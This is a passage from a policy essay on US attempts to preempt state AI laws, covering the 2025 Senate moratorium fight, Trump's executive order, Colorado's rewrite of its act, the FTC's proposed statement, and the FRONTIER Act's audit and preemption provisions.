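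Supporters replied that Congress needed time to write a standard. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that lawmakers should take "a time out" and get the rules right. Obernolte argued more persuasively that delay makes a national law harder to pass. He blamed state legislatures for resisting a federal privacy law the year before, because they felt "a creative ownership" over the laws they had written. On this view, Congress has to stop the states early or it will never replace their laws.

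That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the pause had to last ten years. Governor Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, supported a moratorium of two to four years, which seems much closer to the time Congress would need to write a law. Cruz's summary justified the ten years as "consistent with the budget window" for spending the new money, not by how long Congress would need. Neither the House text nor Cruz's June text required Congress to produce anything before the pause ended.

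Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted Congress to pass a preemptive federal law before a moratorium rather than after. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. In May she told a Senate hearing that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive".

### A compromise that lasted a day

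Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. If every Democrat voted for an amendment to strike the provision, three Republican defectors would produce a tie, and the amendment would fail. With a fourth, it would pass and remove the moratorium. This may be why Cruz put so much effort into winning over one senator.

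On Sunday 29 June they agreed on a new text. It cut the pause to five years and named laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and people's names, voices and likenesses as examples of general laws that states could keep. But the text protected such laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under the same main title, concluded that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the deal. Tennessee's ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate almost by design. The free-market R Street Institute was less concerned, arguing in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new text only named some laws that the exemption for general laws already covered. Even if R Street was right, Tennessee would probably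 have had to defend its law in court to establish that. A coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups made the same objection as Arnold and Bullock.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On Monday night she joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate. She listed online privacy and deepfakes among the subjects on which states had acted and Congress had not. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He blamed "outside interests" and withdrew the compromise.

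Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the 99–1 vote "a clear rejection" of a decade-long federal moratorium. The vote shows that almost no senator thought this moratorium worth defending once it was going to lose, but far fewer than 99 opposed it on the merits. Cruz had not changed his mind overnight, and Steyer, who was delighted with the result, noted that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive "just hours earlier". A vote on the Sunday compromise, with Blackburn still supporting it, could have been very close.

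The vote is even weaker evidence of how senators view preemption in general, because they were not choosing between state laws and a national standard. Cantwell said afterwards that the result would let Congress work on "a new federal framework", but she did not say that it should override state law. The House vote in May is no better as evidence, since the 215 members who voted yes were voting mainly on taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she would not support the final bill if the moratorium was still in it.

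Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had approved the original text, saw the defeat as only a setback. "We're still gonna work it," he said, and he hoped state laws would eventually be preempted. By September, CTA was again asking Congress for a ten-year moratorium.

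## What has Washington tried since, and where does CTA stand?

In September 2025, Fabrizio renewed CTA's request for a ten-year moratorium before a subcommittee of the House oversight committee, which examines how the government runs and doesn't write commercial law. She cited Europe as a warning, saying early reports showed companies holding back consumer features there to avoid breaching the EU's AI Act. But that act is a single set of rules for 27 countries, so her example is about the drawbacks of strict rules and has little to do with a patchwork of differing laws.

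House Republican leaders wanted to attach the pause on state laws to a bill that Congress would have to pass. By 17 November they were considering the annual defence policy bill, as Alvarez reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). The Byrd rule, which had shaped the summer's drafts, doesn't apply to that bill, but in practice the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Negotiators left the pause out of the compromise text that the House passed in December, despite a late push from the White House and Republican leaders, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

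Trump already had a substitute in draft, an executive order that had leaked on 20 November and that the White House had apparently put on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). He signed the final version on 11 December.

### What the executive order could do

An executive order directs federal agencies but can't displace state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives that power to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. The White House evidently knew this. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, says the administration must act with Congress to get a national standard. Until then, the administration would "check the most onerous and excessive laws" through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action.

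The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include those that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

States on the list would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over from building broadband networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification could matter a great deal, because the Supreme Court requires grant conditions to be clear to states when they accept the money. Cruz had asked Congress to attach an AI condition to new broadband money, but the order attached one to money Congress had already provided without it, so a state that lost its share would have a decent case.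 The order also told other agencies to consider making states promise not to enforce such laws while they received discretionary grants, which would work like a small moratorium negotiated grant by grant.

Two independent regulators also got tasks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

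The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and government use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal that it told White House advisers to write. Its text does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, told the president that the administration would not push back on such laws. A later official could drop that policy promise.

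### Did it give companies "breathing room"?

Shapiro welcomed the order the same day. In the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), he said it gave innovators "the breathing room to build boldly and responsibly" and would give lawmakers "the runway to craft smart national policy".

The order gave companies no legal breathing room on the day Shapiro spoke. They still had to obey the same state laws, and a state attorney general could sue a company that stopped. Relief could come only later, if a court struck down a law or a state backed away from one. It is also hard to see how the order provided a runway, since it suspended no state law and Congress was already free to legislate. Shapiro made a stronger point when he ended by calling for a single national standard, which the order could not supply.

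One argument the administration's lawyers could take to court was that some state AI laws regulate business beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A state that applies the same AI rules to local and outside companies can rely on that decision. The argument looks stronger against Tennessee's chatbot law, which punishes training that may happen in another state.

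Another argument was that forcing companies to disclose information can violate the First Amendment. This could succeed against a badly drafted law, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a national standard, because the First Amendment also restricts Congress. A broad ruling against state disclosure rules would endanger federal ones too, including the transparency duties in CTA's own framework.

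Critics disputed the president's authority over state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president lacks authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is right that the order itself can't void state laws, but any administration may ask a court to strike one down, and a state may decide that defending its law isn't worth the trouble.

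### Colorado rewrote its law before a judge ruled

The order named Colorado's 2024 act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results, and both the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on either suit, Broadband Breakfast reported. The new law relies on notice to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

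The campaign achieved much of its aim in Colorado, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Legislators had already postponed the act before the order, so they might well have rewritten it anyway. Because of the rewrite, the suits also produced no ruling on the administration's theories for other states to worry about.

CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast.

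On 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That principle is close to a truism, because valid federal law always overrides a conflicting state law. The dispute is over whether there is a conflict, and the FTC would have to show that a duty to prevent discrimination forces a company to deceive its customers. Colorado's 2024 act did not, on its face, require developers to make their models produce false statements.

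EPIC replied in its comments, "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a formal regulation, if Congress has given it the power. But a policy statement only explains how the agency reads its statute, and a judge can disagree. By the time the FTC published its statement, Colorado had replaced the 2024 act.

### "One rulebook", with exceptions

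The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a set of recommendations, so it had no legal force either. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

CTA issued a statement that day, *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration’s National AI Framework* (2026), promising that "one rulebook for AI will end the chaos of conflicting state AI laws". It asked for a standard "passed by Congress and signed into law by the President", but did not repeat Fabrizio's September 2025 request for a ten-year moratorium.

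CTA also agreed that children need special protection and that "harmful deep fakes should be regulated", but it did not say who should regulate. If CTA would let states keep their own laws on these subjects, much of the patchwork would survive, because states have legislated on deepfakes and chatbots more than on most other AI subjects. If it wants federal rules to replace those laws, Congress has to write them first. In the same statement, CTA opposed any move by Congress to stop AI platforms relying on fair use, the copyright doctrine that AI companies invoke when they train models on other people's work.

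### The draft that Fabrizio welcomed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

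Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state laws with federal rules. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, pay for outside audits and protect whistleblowers. State attorneys general could have enforced these rules alongside the Justice Department. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. The draft would also have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes AI developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated media. States would have kept their laws on how people deploy and use AI, so the 20-person hiring firm would still have had to follow four states' rules.

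The expiry date was meant to make Congress return to the subject after three years. The 2025 moratorium had created no such pressure.

Fabrizio, by then CTA's chief executive, praised the sponsors' collaboration in the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026) and said that the draft "helps advance the conversation". She called a national framework that avoids a patchwork "a key goal", but she did not endorse the text or comment on the audits or the three-year limit. Groups in industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

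### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses. Their duties grow with their size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
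- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the bill if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

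The bill is much tougher than the standard CTA has described. CTA wanted to let companies assess themselves and keep the results private, whereas the bill requires outside auditors and a published, redacted report. The bill also names a regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, both of which CTA's framework lacked.

The preemption clause, Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The savings clauses let states keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on their own governments' use of AI. The Office of Congresswoman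 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

The drafting leaves some gaps. California could argue that its duties aren't "new" because it enacted them in 2025, although the sponsors plainly meant to cover them. The bill's definition of a developer also has no computing threshold. If a small laboratory trained a specialised biology model using well below 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to it, but a court might still hold that states could not make it disclose its safety tests. Another court might allow the state rule, because the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models.

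A more practical problem is that states could lose the power to enforce their safety framework requirements before the federal ones applied. Section 9 does not delay preemption, but developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to fix this. Section 9's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date.

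The narrowing won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock, who had co-written the legal critiques of the 2025 moratorium, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

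The July bill would help the startups in Shapiro's letters and articles less than the June draft would have. AB 2013 would probably survive because it does not address catastrophic risk, so small developers would still have to publish summaries of their training data. Section 9 would displace frontier laws that already exempt most startups, so a startup would benefit mainly if its suppliers passed on some of their savings.

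Trahan's office did not quote CTA or CCIA among the bill's supporters in July. Their absence doesn't show whether they were opposed, undecided or not asked. Fabrizio welcomed an earlier text in June, but it had broader preemption, so that statement doesn't establish CTA's position on the later version.

### A floor in place of a ceiling

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes Section 9 to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by 29 November.

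One of those details is who decides whether a state law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. It might keep its reporting rule if a court compared the two laws one duty at a time, but lose it if the court compared them as a whole.

A federal floor would give the campaign little of what it has asked for. It would displace weaker state laws, but companies that met the federal standard would rarely have trouble complying with those anyway. California could still set stricter rules, and a developer selling nationwide would have to follow them. Companies would get a common baseline, which might discourage some states from writing their own laws, but meeting it would not guarantee compliance in every state.

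That bargain is hard to reconcile with CTA's 2024 call for a ceiling. CTA could still decide that a federal law with a floor is better than none, particularly if it expects a later Congress to be less friendly.

The next Congress will probably be less friendly. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers in January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but sees a chance of a federal standard. H.R. 9925 was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any version with a floor would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has spent a year trying to remove the stricter state laws that a floor would protect.
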